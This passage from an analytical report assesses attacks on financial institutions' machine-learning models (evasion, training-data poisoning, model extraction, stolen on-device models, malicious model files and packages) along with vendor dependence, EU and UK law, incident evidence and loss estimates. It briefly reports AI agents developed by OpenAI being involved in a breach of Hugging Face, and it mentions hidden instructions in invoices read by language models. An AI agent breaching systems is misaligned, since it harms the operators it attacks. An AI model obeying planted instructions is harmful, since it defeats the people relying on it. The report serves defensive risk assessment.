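| Extraction through queries | Slow, with one decision per payment | Faster for anyone with a client account | Unnecessary |
| Theft of the model file | Needs a break-in or an insider | Needs a break-in or an insider at the vendor | Open to anyone with the app |
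| Alteration of the model | Needs a break-in or an insider | Needs the same at the vendor, but affects every client | Easy, but only on the attacker's own phone |
| Poisoning through submitted cases | Slow | Possible through false reports, which other clients' data dilutes | Closed unless phones send data back |

Evasion is possible in every hosting environment because a bank has to accept payment orders from its customers, and a thief with a stolen password looks like a customer. Better hosting helps because it can keep the thief from practising on the model or learning how it works. But Carminati's black-box attacker got most of his transfers through without querying the bank's model or seeing its file. A rented language model that reads claims is also exposed, because the insurer has to accept invoices from claimants however well the developer guards the model file.

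### Models on customers' phones

Most of the evidence on stolen model files comes from phone apps, because researchers can download and inspect thousands of them. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) examined 46,753 Android apps from American and Chinese app stores and found machine-learning models in 1,468, including 82 finance apps. Of the 1,468, 602 (41%) had unencrypted models, which anyone who unpacked the app could copy.

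Encryption gave limited protection, because an app has to decrypt a model before using it. The researchers ran encrypted apps on a phone they controlled and copied the decrypted models from its memory. They report in the abstract that this worked for 66% of the protected apps. Elsewhere they trace the extracted models to 347 apps, by their count 43% of the protected ones, so the 66% probably refers only to the apps they ran.

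Liveness detection was the most common function of these models, and many apps also read identity documents or bank cards. One vendor's liveness model appeared in 81 apps, so a fraudster who extracted it from one could prepare an attack on the same check in the other 80.

These figures are old, and 88% of the apps with models came from Chinese stores. Only six were finance apps from Google Play, so the study is weak evidence of how a European bank's app would do today. More recent work suggests the basic weakness remains. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review, describes a study that extracted 16,500 models from more than 200,000 Android apps, and a tool, DeMistify, that reused the models in 1,250 of 1,511 top apps. *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025) recovered a model from Google's SafetyCore phone app. The paper explains that downloading a model only when the app needs it doesn't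 keep it secret either, because someone with full control of the phone can capture it as it loads.

In a 2026 survey of AI on phones, also titled *SoK*, Huang, Zheng and colleagues caution that having the model file does not guarantee a successful attack. They consider control of the inputs a strong assumption, because the phone's owner normally decides what the model receives. To fool a traffic-sign app, for instance, an attacker has to get an altered sign in front of somebody else's camera. An identity fraudster does not face this obstacle, because he owns the phone and can show its camera whatever he likes. One attack in the survey fooled the models in 38 of 53 Android apps that had adapted publicly available models. The survey's caution is reasonable, but it is less reassuring for banks than for most other users of these models.

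*Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (2026) argues that what an attacker learns from a model on one device can help him fool models on other devices that he cannot inspect. For example, if a bank's server runs the same liveness model as its app, an attacker who inspects the model in the app also learns how the server's model works.

A bank can reduce this risk by having the app send the original video to a server, which checks the phone's result with a different model. This protects against an altered app, but not against a good deepfake that fools both models. It also means sending and storing more pictures of customers' faces, which running the model on the phone was partly meant to avoid. Phones have a protected area that other software cannot normally read, but Sun and colleagues found that 54% of the apps with models used the graphics processor, which is hard to reach from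 that area.

### Malicious files, packages and shared machines

A model may be compromised before the bank installs it. Banks and their vendors download trained models from public repositories and build on free software packages that other people maintain.

Part of the risk comes from the file format. A file in Python's pickle format contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and the computer carries them out when it opens the file. Whoever makes the file can add other instructions, such as one that sends passwords to another machine. In February 2024, the security company JFrog reported finding about 100 models with malicious code on Hugging Face, the best-known public repository. One gave an outsider control of any computer that opened it. Some of the files may have been experiments by security researchers, and 100 was a tiny share of the hundreds of thousands of models on the site.

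A bank that never downloads a model can have the same problem. Developers often save random forests and similar models as pickle files, so an intruder who replaces the bank's own model file may gain control of the scoring server as well as the scores. The safetensors format avoids the risk to the server because it stores only numbers, but those numbers can still contain a backdoor.

Attackers can also compromise a system through the software packages it installs. In December 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public index of Python software, under the name of a component used by PyTorch, one of the main tools for building neural networks. For five days, people who installed PyTorch's test version on Linux could get the malicious package, which collected files and access keys from their computers. The stable version was not affected. Two years later, attackers got cryptocurrency-mining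 software into several releases of Ultralytics, a popular image-recognition package. They could have used the same access to insert code that altered the model's answers.

With shared hosting, the provider runs many customers' models on the same machines and relies on software to keep them apart. Researchers at the security company Wiz showed in 2024 that this separation could fail. They uploaded a model containing their own code to Hugging Face's hosting service and found a way that might have let them reach other customers' models. At another hosting company, Replicate, they found a flaw that could have let them read or change other customers' questions and answers. Both companies fixed the flaws. The demonstrations show that such attacks were possible, but not that criminals had used them. In July 2026, AI agents developed by OpenAI were involved in a breach of Hugging Face. Khaleej Times'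 *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) lists this breach among the incidents behind regulators' growing concern.

Most defences against these attacks are ordinary software security. A bank can keep its own checked copies of packages and open unfamiliar models on a machine with no network connection. It can also record a digital fingerprint of each approved model file and check the file against it whenever the scoring server starts. This check detects a replaced file, but not one that was already malicious when the bank approved it. Holding back new versions of packages also delays the security fixes that some of them contain.

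The need to break in first is probably a weaker obstacle than it was a few years ago. Yong (2026) argues in *When machines attack*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, that the most advanced AI models reduce the expertise, time and resources that a sophisticated attack requires. But a thief who does break in may well prefer customers' money or data to a fraud model.

### How far firms rely on vendors

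The most recent British figures come from a survey that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published on 26 October 2026. Of 196 firms, 86% reported using AI. Outside companies supplied 39% of the AI systems and 53% of those the firms considered most important, according to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). In the regulators' 2024 survey, outside companies supplied a third of AI uses, up from 17% in 2022.

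The rise since 2024 is less certain than it looks. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the firms and the questions changed between the two surveys, and that most of the detailed findings rest on 105 full responses. The ten largest respondents account for 62% of the most important systems, so the 53% depends heavily on what a few large firms have bought. A vendor's model that runs on the bank's own servers presumably counts the same as a shared service, although the two give attackers different opportunities.

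Institutions commonly seem to combine in-house and outside technology for fraud detection. *ING Warns of Massive Acceleration in AI Attacks on Banks* (PYMNTS, 2026) cites PYMNTS's own research, which found that 93% of institutions building their own fraud systems combined them with outside technology. The article doesn't say how much of the work the outside technology did.

Firms know much less about the models they buy than about those they build. In the British survey, 77% relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built themselves, but only 24% did so for systems from outside. For outside systems, most relied on the vendor's assurances and the contract. A bank can still test a purchased model by submitting altered payments and counting how many get through, if the contract allows it. But it has to ask the vendor how the vendor checks the training data for planted records.

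Even a good test goes out of date when the vendor changes the model. In February 2026, a discussion group of firms and regulators noted that firms have limited control over such updates (Bank of England, *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). Suppose an insurer tests a rented language model on 200 invoices with hidden instructions, and the model follows the instructions in two. After the next update, that number could be zero or 20, and the insurer won't know until it repeats the test. Many firms might miss such a change, since checks before deployment were much more common in the survey than monitoring and periodic review afterwards, according to Lewis Silkin.

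An insurer could avoid unexpected updates by running an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the numbers learned in training, on its own servers. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) notes that new providers have entered this market and that high-performance models have become cheaper. But an attacker can download the same model and practise attacks on it, and the insurer becomes responsible for protecting its own version.

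### Pooled detection and shared failures

A vendor that serves many banks can catch frauds that no single bank could recognise alone. If someone uses one phone to open an account at each of nine banks in an afternoon, the vendor can see nine applications from the same device where each bank sees only one. Pooling data also helps with rare frauds, because 20 banks together may have enough confirmed cases to train a model when each has only a handful.

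The drawback is that banks sharing a model also share its mistakes. Suppose 20 banks have separate detectors, and each detector has a 10% chance of missing a particular type of fraud. On average, two banks miss it. If all 20 use the same detector, the average is still two, but there is a 10% chance that every bank misses the fraud and a 90% chance that none does.

A shared detector also saves the attacker work. If he can try ten types of fraud, the chance that a given detector misses at least one is about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). With separate detectors, he could expect to find a weakness at 13 of the 20 banks, but he would have to search at each one, whereas a weakness in a shared detector works at every bank once he finds it. In practice, the banks' detection is not identical, because they set different thresholds and add their own rules. The vendor may also notice the fraud sooner, because one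 unexplained loss at each of 20 banks makes 20 losses in its data, and it can correct the model for all of them at once.

Whether pooling helps overall probably depends on how quickly the vendor learns about missed frauds. The shared detector has a large advantage if banks report them within days, but if customers take two months to notice, a thief can use the same weakness at every bank in the meantime. A bank can make the thief's job harder at modest cost by keeping its own simple model or a few rules alongside the vendor's model.

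An outage at a shared vendor also affects all its clients at once. Each bank must then either let payments through without a score or stop them. Letting them through gives fraudsters an opening that requires no knowledge of the model, while stopping them leaves honest customers unable to pay. A bank could keep small payments moving with basic rules on its own servers, such as a limit on first payments to new accounts.

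Vendors in turn depend on a few larger companies. In the British survey, the three biggest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of the relationships firms reported with such providers, and the three biggest suppliers of models through data connections accounted for 54%. Many firms described their cloud provider as critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested a plan for leaving it. The Financial Stability Board adds that some companies now supply both the models and the computers they run on. If a bank changes its fraud vendor, the new one may therefore run on the same cloud.

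Supervisors know little about which firms depend on which AI providers. A Financial Stability Board survey in early 2025 received 28 responses from authorities. Many of these authorities asked firms whether they used AI from outside providers, but only a few asked how important it was. According to a Reuters report carried by Khaleej Times, euro-area supervisors have since asked banks to map their use of AI, including through outside providers, and to make sure they can switch systems off and restart them in a controlled way. Significant gaps remained at some banks.

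### Legal duties that stay with the institution

The EU's AI Act contains the most specific legal duty to protect models against attack. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, they must include measures against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. These measures cover evasion and poisoning, and probably extraction.

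Whether Article 15 applies depends on what the model does:

- Models that assess people's creditworthiness are high-risk.
- Models that detect financial fraud are expressly excluded from that category.
- Models that assess risk or set prices for individuals in life and health insurance are high-risk, but the Act doesn't list motor or home insurance.

The Act's strictest security duty therefore does not cover the fraud detector, although thieves have more reason to attack it than almost any other model the bank uses.

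The duty has also been delayed. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force that July. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and life and health insurance, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Article 15 binds the system's provider, normally the company that develops it and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A bank that builds a credit model for its own use is the provider. If it buys one, the vendor is the provider, but the bank must follow the instructions for use, arrange competent human oversight, monitor the system and make sure the data it feeds in is suitable. A bank that turns a rented general-purpose language model into a tool for assessing borrowers would probably become the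 provider of a high-risk system. It would then have to show the system resists attack, even though it cannot inspect the underlying model.

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to most EU banks and insurers since 17 January 2025, fills much of the gap for fraud detectors. It covers a firm's information technology whether or not it is high-risk under the AI Act. A firm that outsources a service remains fully responsible for its obligations. It must keep a register of its technology contracts, consider whether it depends too heavily on one provider, and have a plan for leaving any provider that supports a critical or important function. Contracts for those functions must give the firm rights of access, inspection and audit. The EU's supervisors also oversee the most critical technology providers directly, and named 19 of them in November 2025.

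DORA is written for failures and breaches of computer systems, so it fits some attacks better than others. If serious enough, the theft of a model file or a malicious package in the scoring software could count as an incident that the firm must report. A thief whose £650 transfer scores just below the threshold has not compromised any system, because the detector worked as designed but misclassified the transfer. Firms probably have to deal with this kind of attack mainly under the rules on payments and fraud.

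Neither law covers British firms' domestic business, but these firms still cannot pass responsibility to a vendor. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that the Financial Conduct Authority holds firms responsible for what happens to consumers when they use AI-supported tools. The regulator proposed no new rules when it published examples of good practice in October 2026. It still expects firms to stress-test their AI, maintain fallback options and know whether they rely on a single model, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). A stress test that only simulates an outage would miss evasion, so a bank would also need to test the model with altered payments and applications.

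## How likely each attack is, from incidents and surveys

To decide which attacks to test its models against first, a bank needs some idea of how often each one happens, but nobody publishes a count. Most of the evidence comes from incident collections, which largely repeat news reports, and surveys of people who build models, few of whom work in finance.

### Incidents on record

*Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024, since updated) lists nine collections of AI incidents and flaws, with their sizes in July 2026. The largest, run by the OECD, has more than 16,600 entries. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit organisation, has more than 1,500. These totals are a poor guide to how common attacks on models are, because both collections also cover unethical uses of AI, which involve no attacker, and criminals' use of AI. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue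 of attacks on AI kept by the American research organisation MITRE, is more relevant but has only 31 case studies.

In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) reviewed the ATLAS cases and added attacks presented as realistic in well-known papers. They dropped cases with no second source and cases in which people had fooled the model without using algorithms. Eight remained, and several of these were demonstrations by researchers, not crimes. None was a poisoning attack by someone with little or partial knowledge of the model, although they looked for one. The second filter removes the simple tricks that a fraudster would try first, so the eight cases are weak evidence of how often people fool models by hand.

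The best-documented cases in or near finance are evasions of identity checks. In early 2024, Hong Kong police said that fraudsters had used eight stolen identity cards for 90 loan applications and 54 bank account registrations between July and September 2023, and had used deepfakes to fool face recognition at least 20 times. ATLAS includes a similar case from China, in which two people used manipulated video to get past a local tax system's face recognition and issued false invoices. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, reported in November 2024 that financial firms had been filing more reports of suspected deepfakes since 2023, often involving forged identity documents.

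### The fraud detector that attackers supposedly poisoned

*Artificial intelligence and cybersecurity in banking sector* (Kovačević, Radenković and Nikolić, 2024) describes a case in which attackers manipulated the training data of a financial institution's fraud detector, which then approved fraudulent transactions. If this happened as described, it would be the clearest known example of poisoning in finance.

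Kovačević and colleagues name no institution, date or amount, and they cite no source for the incident. They make the claim twice in almost the same words. It first appears at the end of a list of attack types that they attribute to Koball and colleagues (2024), which may be its source, and then again straight after a scenario they call hypothetical. The text doesn't show whether they had a real case in mind or an illustration that came to be reported as fact.

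Even a real case should count towards an estimate of how common poisoning is only if someone can show who changed which records and that the detector had caught such frauds before. A detector can also start approving frauds because the bank retrained it on similar ones that nobody reported, without anyone having tried to corrupt the data.

### Attacks that practitioners have seen

Anonymous surveys reveal some of the incidents that firms keep secret. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) asked 139 people who work with AI whether anyone had ever circumvented their systems. Twenty-four (17.3%) said yes, but only five described an attack on a model. Of the rest, nine gave too little detail to classify, six described data breaches, and four described ordinary attacks, such as intruders using the firm's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

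Three of the five reports were of evasion. In one, users spammed a job-search system to improve their chances. The other two were recognition errors in self-driving cars, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. One of the two poisoning reports was too vague to assess. In the other, employees of a partner company who felt threatened by automation stalled or sabotaged their work labelling training data.

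None of the five descriptions mentions a bank or an insurer, but only about seven respondents worked in finance or insurance. Even if one financial firm in five had suffered an attack on a model, a random sample of seven would include no victim 21% of the time (0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21).

The table sorts the cases by type of attack and gives the evidence for each.

| Case | Attack | Target | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
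| Deepfakes with stolen identity cards, Hong Kong | Evasion | Face recognition for loans and bank accounts | Police statement |
| Wigs and fake driving licences, New Jersey | Evasion | ID.me's checks for unemployment claims | Federal prosecutors |
| Manipulated video, China | Evasion | Face recognition in a tax system | ATLAS case study |
| Edited pictures sent to Admiral | Possibly evasion | Insurance claims | The insurer's own examples, which it caught |
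| Mass copying of Claude | Extraction | A general language model | Anthropic's accusation, supported by three US agencies |
| Sabotaged labels | Poisoning | An unnamed company's model | One anonymous survey answer |
| Detector that approved frauds | Poisoning | An unnamed financial institution | Two sentences without a source |

### What practitioners fear

For the best-known survey of fears about attacks on machine-learning models, Microsoft researchers interviewed 28 organisations, only two of them banks. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) report in the results of *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* that 22 of the 25 organisations that answered the question lacked the right tools to secure their models, but they give the figure as 25 of 28 in the introduction. All 28 said that the security of their AI mattered to the business, but only six were ready to assign staff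 to it.

The team asked each organisation which of the 11 attacks on Microsoft's list would affect it most. Ten chose poisoning, six model stealing and two adversarial examples. (The published answers add up to 29, one more than the number of organisations.) The question was about harm, not likelihood, so a firm could reasonably choose an attack it never expected to see. Later papers nonetheless cite the result as evidence that industry worries mainly about poisoning.

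Publicity may also have influenced the answers. Kumar and colleagues suspect that many respondents were thinking of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post racist messages in 2016. One financial technology company, which recommends products to its users, named Tay as its worry. Tay is a poor comparison for a fraud detector because it learned in real time from anyone who wrote to it, whereas a bank decides which payments to label as fraud and when to retrain.

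In the 2022 survey, Grosse and colleagues asked about the most pressing security problems before naming any attack. Poisoning came up seven times, evasion three times and model stealing once, while ordinary security problems, such as access control, came up 35 times. Poisoning had also ranked first among the attacks in Microsoft's interviews, but model stealing ranked above evasion. Later in Grosse's survey, respondents who considered poisoning irrelevant most often said that outsiders couldn't reach their training data, and those who considered evasion irrelevant most often said that outsiders couldn't reach the model's inputs. A bank can sometimes say this about its training data but never about its model's inputs, because its customers supply them.

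*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger survey, of 271 practitioners, on what outsiders could reach. It found that all six attacks studied were possible in practice. But it also found that poisoning research tends to assume attackers can alter an unrealistically large share of the training data, and that research on extraction and black-box evasion tends to assume too many queries. This is a reason to discount experiments that need thousands of queries, but not Tramèr's attack on logistic regressions, which needed 41.

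The newest survey, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), adds little because it had only 12 respondents, some recruited at a conference in 2023. People with a background in security were more worried about attacks on models, while a background in machine learning made no significant difference. For work experience, the p-values were 0.035 for security and 0.056 for machine learning, and with 12 people the difference between them means almost nothing. If the pattern is real, a survey's results depend partly on how many security specialists answer it.

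### Guesswork and gradients

People's fears are weak evidence of what attackers do. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that attackers mostly guess. Four of the six researchers worked at technology or security companies. They reason that criminals choose the cheapest method that works, and that simple methods still work. They quote the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said that the expensive part is building a tool that produces many different attacks without leaving a recognisable pattern, not computing an adversarial example.

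Apruzzese and colleagues looked in the AI Incident Database for incidents caused by adversarial examples and found none, according to their slides from February 2023. A security company then gave them data from a phishing detector in daily use. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 web pages, which experts had to check. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, the team found tricks that have been known for decades.

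This evidence is useful but incomplete, because the 9,000 pages were only those the detector was unsure about. A good gradient attack could make the detector confident that a phishing page was harmless, so nobody would check it. At the end of the slides, the team says it can't yet prove whether real attackers compute gradients.

In a 2021 competition, participants had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of the field. The third-placed team submitted first and the winners last, so the winners seem to have saved queries by spending more time. A criminal who can easily make many queries would probably use more of them to save time.

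*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, still says that there is no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients, but it cites Apruzzese's team for this, so it isn't independent confirmation. The economic argument may be going out of date. If AI agents can now do much of the engineering that Sophos considered expensive, sophisticated attacks will become cheaper.

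None of this means evasion is rare. A fraudster who retries a blocked transfer with a smaller amount is changing an input to get past a model, which takes no mathematics. One respondent in the 2022 survey had seen users try different comments to find out what triggered a spam filter and then share the results.

Carminati and colleagues put fraud at between 0.1% and 1% of transactions, and the best detector in their tests missed about 4% of ordinary frauds. At those rates, a bank with a million payments a day would miss roughly 40 to 400 frauds daily. The bank can't tell from payment records which of these fraudsters had adapted to the detector and which were lucky, but a large bank can safely assume that somebody tries to evade its detector every day. Evasion that uses a gradient or a surrogate model is probably rare for now.

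So evasion can be routine even if real attackers don't compute gradients. Much of the apparent disagreement comes from researchers who use "adversarial attack" only for attacks computed by an algorithm.

### Is poisoning really so unlikely?

Raff and colleagues put the probability of poisoning close to zero, whatever the attacker knows. Their main argument is that anyone able to change large amounts of training data could do something more profitable. They rate evasion by outsiders as realistic, and extraction as possible but solvable with existing tools. They based these ratings on their own judgement, not on counts of attacks.

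That argument is convincing for attacks by outsiders but weaker for attacks by insiders. The sabotaged labels in the 2022 survey conflict with a probability close to zero. The workers didn't need to break in, and they wanted to protect their jobs rather than make a profit. Raff and colleagues suggest digitally signing each record and its label so that any later change is obvious. They acknowledge that this would not stop a labeller from entering the wrong label to begin with, and recommend giving the same records to several labellers.

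The case for treating poisoning as the main worry therefore depends on how hard it is to notice and how many decisions one change can affect, not on how often it happens. A bank that has caught employees falsifying loan files has no reason to assume that nobody would falsify training data. By that comparison, though, insider poisoning is about as likely as other rare kinds of internal fraud and far less common than evasion.

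### Copying that leaves no loss

Extraction is the attack most likely to go unnoticed. Fraud leads to a complaint, and a badly poisoned model eventually makes too many mistakes, but someone who copies a pricing model leaves only a series of quote requests. Developers of language models found large-scale copying when they looked for it, while most insurers may never have looked. Bieringer and colleagues, drawing on 32 anonymous reports, include the reverse engineering of existing models among their examples of real attacks.

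Raff and colleagues, however, point out that a stolen copy of a model is at best as good as the original, so a capable rival might as well build its own. This argument applies better to credit scoring than to insurance pricing, where a rival may want to know what a particular competitor charges. Systematic collection of insurance quotes is therefore plausible and perhaps common. Copying a bank's fraud detector through queries is probably rare, because each query is a payment, and the thief can lose a card by making it.

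### Ordinary intrusion as the rival explanation

Many practitioners think all three attacks matter less than conventional hacking. A security analyst in Microsoft's interviews named phishing emails and malware as the organisation's top threats and said attacks on models looked "futuristic". In the 2022 survey, data breaches and other ordinary attacks made up ten of the 15 incidents that respondents described clearly enough to classify. Apruzzese and colleagues add that experts hired to attack machine-learning systems often get in through weaknesses unrelated to the model.

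Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should work on security before robustness. By security they mean the processes and infrastructure around a model, and by robustness the model's own resistance to adversarial inputs. Their formula shows how much depends on the frequency of attacks. Let *A* be the accuracy of the ordinary model, *p* the share of cases that are attacks and *z* the accuracy lost by making the model robust. If a successful attack costs the same as any other mistake, a robust model is worth having only when

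*z* < *A* × *p*.

If a model is 95% accurate and attacks occur in 1% of cases, the firm should give up no more than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. If attacks occur in 0.1% of cases, the limit falls to about 0.1 points, which leaves almost no room for adversarial training.

But assuming equal costs is unrealistic for banks. If a successful attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary mistake, the same calculation with attacks in 0.1% of cases gives a limit of 8.6 points. Raff and colleagues accept that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude, for instance when a borrower moves the money to a country that won't help recover it. Their general advice therefore doesn't apply to fraud detection without figures for the losses.

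### Why so few cases become public

Bieringer and colleagues note that most incident databases depend on news articles rather than reports from the firms concerned. Firms have little reason to report attacks, since a bank that describes how someone evaded its detector also helps other attackers. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) called the ATLAS list, which then had 15 cases, probably "a severe undercount" for similar reasons.

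The way banks record fraud hides more cases of evasion. When a customer reports a stolen transfer, the bank logs it as payment fraud. It does not need to find out whether the thief chose the amount to get past the fraud detector, and often cannot.

Suppose, using invented figures, that banks notice 10% of the attacks on their models, recognise 20% of those as more than ordinary fraud, and let 5% of the recognised cases become public. Only one attack in 1,000 would then become public, and after 1,000 attacks there would still be a 37% chance that none had (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). The absence of confirmed poisoning or extraction at banks is therefore good evidence against constant, large-scale attacks, but very weak evidence against a few dozen a year.

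Bieringer and colleagues expect more first-hand reports once laws such as the EU's AI Act require them. This may not help much with fraud. The reporting duty they quote applies to developers of general-purpose models, and neither the Act's high-risk rules nor DORA is designed for a transfer that gets past a fraud detector.

Forecasts can also overestimate how common these attacks are. In 2020 the research firm Gartner predicted that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would use poisoned training data, model theft or adversarial examples. Nothing in the incident collections or surveys suggests that the actual share was close to 30%.

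### Attacks with AI in supervisors' warnings

Official lists of threats rarely include counts, so they don't show how common each attack is. A US Treasury report on AI and cybersecurity in financial services, published in March 2024, separated criminals' use of AI from attacks on firms' AI systems, and put poisoning, evasion and model extraction in the second group. FS-ISAC, through which financial firms share information about threats, published its own classification, *Adversarial AI Frameworks*, in February 2024. Like Microsoft's list of 11 attacks, these help a bank check for attacks it has overlooked, but they are not evidence that anybody has carried out a particular attack on a bank.

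The warnings of 2026 mostly concern attacks that use AI. Yong's paper for the Bank for International Settlements is about advanced models that make sophisticated hacking easier. According to Reuters, banking watchdogs are concerned partly because OpenAI's AI agents breached Hugging Face. Euro-area supervisors have asked banks to map their AI and be able to switch it off. That request is mainly about dependence on these systems, although a bank could also switch off a model it found to be poisoned.

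In the clearest official warning of 2026 about an attack on models, the NSA, CISA and FBI warned about the copying of American language models. These are security agencies, not financial supervisors.

These warnings are therefore not evidence that criminals are already poisoning or copying banks' credit models. But if AI makes break-ins easier, it could indirectly make evasion more likely, because more thieves could obtain an exact copy of a fraud detector and use it to plan transfers that get through.

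## What each attack can cost

A single fraud seldom costs a bank much. The damage depends more on how often the attacker can repeat it before anyone notices, how much of the money comes back and what the bank spends on putting things right. For one kind of attack, the expected annual loss is

*n* × (*k* × *L* × (1 − *r*) × *s* + *c*),

where

- *n* is the number of attacks that work in an average year (0.02 means one every 50 years),
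- *k* is the number of successful frauds per attack before the bank stops it,
- *L* is the loss from each of those frauds,
- *r* is the share of the money that the bank recovers,
- *s* is the share of the remaining loss that the bank pays itself, and
- *c* is the cost of investigating and repairing the damage from one attack.

The time to detection affects *k*. If a gang gets five transfers of £2,000 past a detector every day, the bank loses £70,000 if it notices after a week and £600,000 if it notices after 60 days. Early detection also raises *r*, because the receiving bank can freeze money that the gang hasn't yet moved on.

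### What payment fraud cost in 2025

Criminals stole £1.28 billion through payment fraud in 2025, 4% more than in 2024, according to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), which uses data from the trade body's members. The table leaves out cheques, which accounted for £4.1 million.

| Type of fraud | Losses | Cases | Average per case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Card payments the customer didn't authorise | £594.9m | 3,775,687 | £158 |
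| Transfers by someone who broke into online, mobile or telephone banking | £104.4m | 37,646 | £2,773 |
| Payments that customers made themselves because a criminal deceived them | £576.4m | 248,070 | £2,324 |

The second row is closest to the attacks in the transfer experiments. All of these transfers got past the banks' checks, so £104.4 million is an upper limit on the reported cost of evasion in this channel. The true cost is lower because some thieves will have got through by luck, without trying to evade the detector. The banks stopped another £240.2 million, or 70p of every £1 that thieves tried to steal. The €34,000 per victim in the worst poisoning simulation was roughly ten times the average loss in this row, so it is a poor guide to ordinary losses.

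The fraud in the third row is harder for a model to detect because the real customer logs in from her usual device. UK Finance notes that investment scams often start with small, ordinary-looking payments, which make the later, larger ones harder to spot. Romance scams involve 9.7 payments on average. A slow build-up like this can mislead the bank's model even if the criminals never think about the model.

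Estimates of the fraud rate vary widely. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026) puts fraud at about one payment in 10,000, whereas Carminati's team put it at between 10 and 100 in 10,000. A bank estimating its losses should start from its own fraud cases.

### Who pays

UK banks refund almost all unauthorised card fraud, according to UK Finance. For online purchases, card-scheme rules often pass the loss on to the shop if it didn't check the cardholder's identity properly.

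The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-70/25* (2026) requires banks in the EU to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, even if they believe the customer was grossly negligent. The only exception is when the bank has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud and reports those grounds to the authorities. The case concerned a Polish customer who typed her login details into a fake banking site and lost about €700. Her bank had refused a refund on the grounds of gross negligence. Under the ruling, a bank can sue the customer after refunding her, but has to prove the negligence. According to European Law Blog's *Payment Fraud and Consumer Protection in EU Law*, the Polish court that referred the case had observed that customers usually had to sue the banks. A lawsuit over €700 may cost the bank more than it recovers,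 so banks will probably bear most small losses from now on.

Customers have less protection when a scammer tricks them into making the payment themselves. The European Banking Authority's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* found that users bore about 85% of the €2.2 billion lost through credit transfers in 2024, mainly because of such scams. They bore 38% of card losses, but this share ranged from 12% to over 87% depending on the country, according to PwC Legal. A proposed EU regulation would give consumers a right to a refund when a criminal impersonates their bank, unless they were grossly negligent. The Council adopted it in October 2026, but the European Parliament had not yet voted on it by mid-November, according to The Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026).

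Britain already requires firms to reimburse most victims of these scams. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that they repaid 88% of the money lost in eligible claims between October 2024 and March 2026. They rejected only 3% of claims on the grounds that the customer had been careless. Firms may deduct up to £100, except from vulnerable customers, according to FStech's *PSR reveals 88% of money lost to APP scams reimbursed*. But the rules exclude payments to foreign accounts and losses above £85,000. Across the wider range of payments that UK Finance counts, victims got back 61% of their losses in 2025.

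Victims must also claim within 13 months of the payment. People sometimes take years to realise that an investment was fake, so slow detection can shift the loss from the bank to the customer.

The sending and receiving firms share the cost of these refunds, so a weak model at one bank can cost another bank money. Suppose a deepfake gets a criminal through the identity check at Bank B, and 30 customers of other banks each send £1,110, the average scam payment in 2025, to his new account. If the firms split the refunds equally, Bank B pays about £16,650 and the victims' banks together pay the same, even though the deepfake fooled only Bank B's check.

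It is unclear how much the British rules have reduced fraud. Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) describes an independent evaluation that found lower losses and a net benefit in the first year. UK Finance objects that the evaluation undercounts scams that victims discover late, and reports that losses from scam payments rose 19% in 2025. The evaluation and UK Finance's figures cover different payments and periods, so both could be right.

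### Three attacks on one invented bank

This example uses a hypothetical bank with 5% of Britain's remote banking fraud. Based on the 2025 figures, thieves would steal from 1,882 of its customers' accounts in a year. The national number of cases and the average loss, rounded to £2,770, come from data, and every other input below is an assumption.

| Input | Evasion | Poisoning | Extraction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
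| Successful attacks a year (*n*) | 376 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| Frauds per attack before detection (*k*) | 1 | 2,000 | 300 |
| Loss per fraud (*L*) | £2,770 | £2,770 | £2,770 |
| Share recovered (*r*) | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Share of the rest that the bank pays (*s*) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cost of response per attack (*c*) | £150 | £1,000,000 | £100,000 |
| Cost to the bank of one attack | £2,643 | £5,986,000 | £847,900 |
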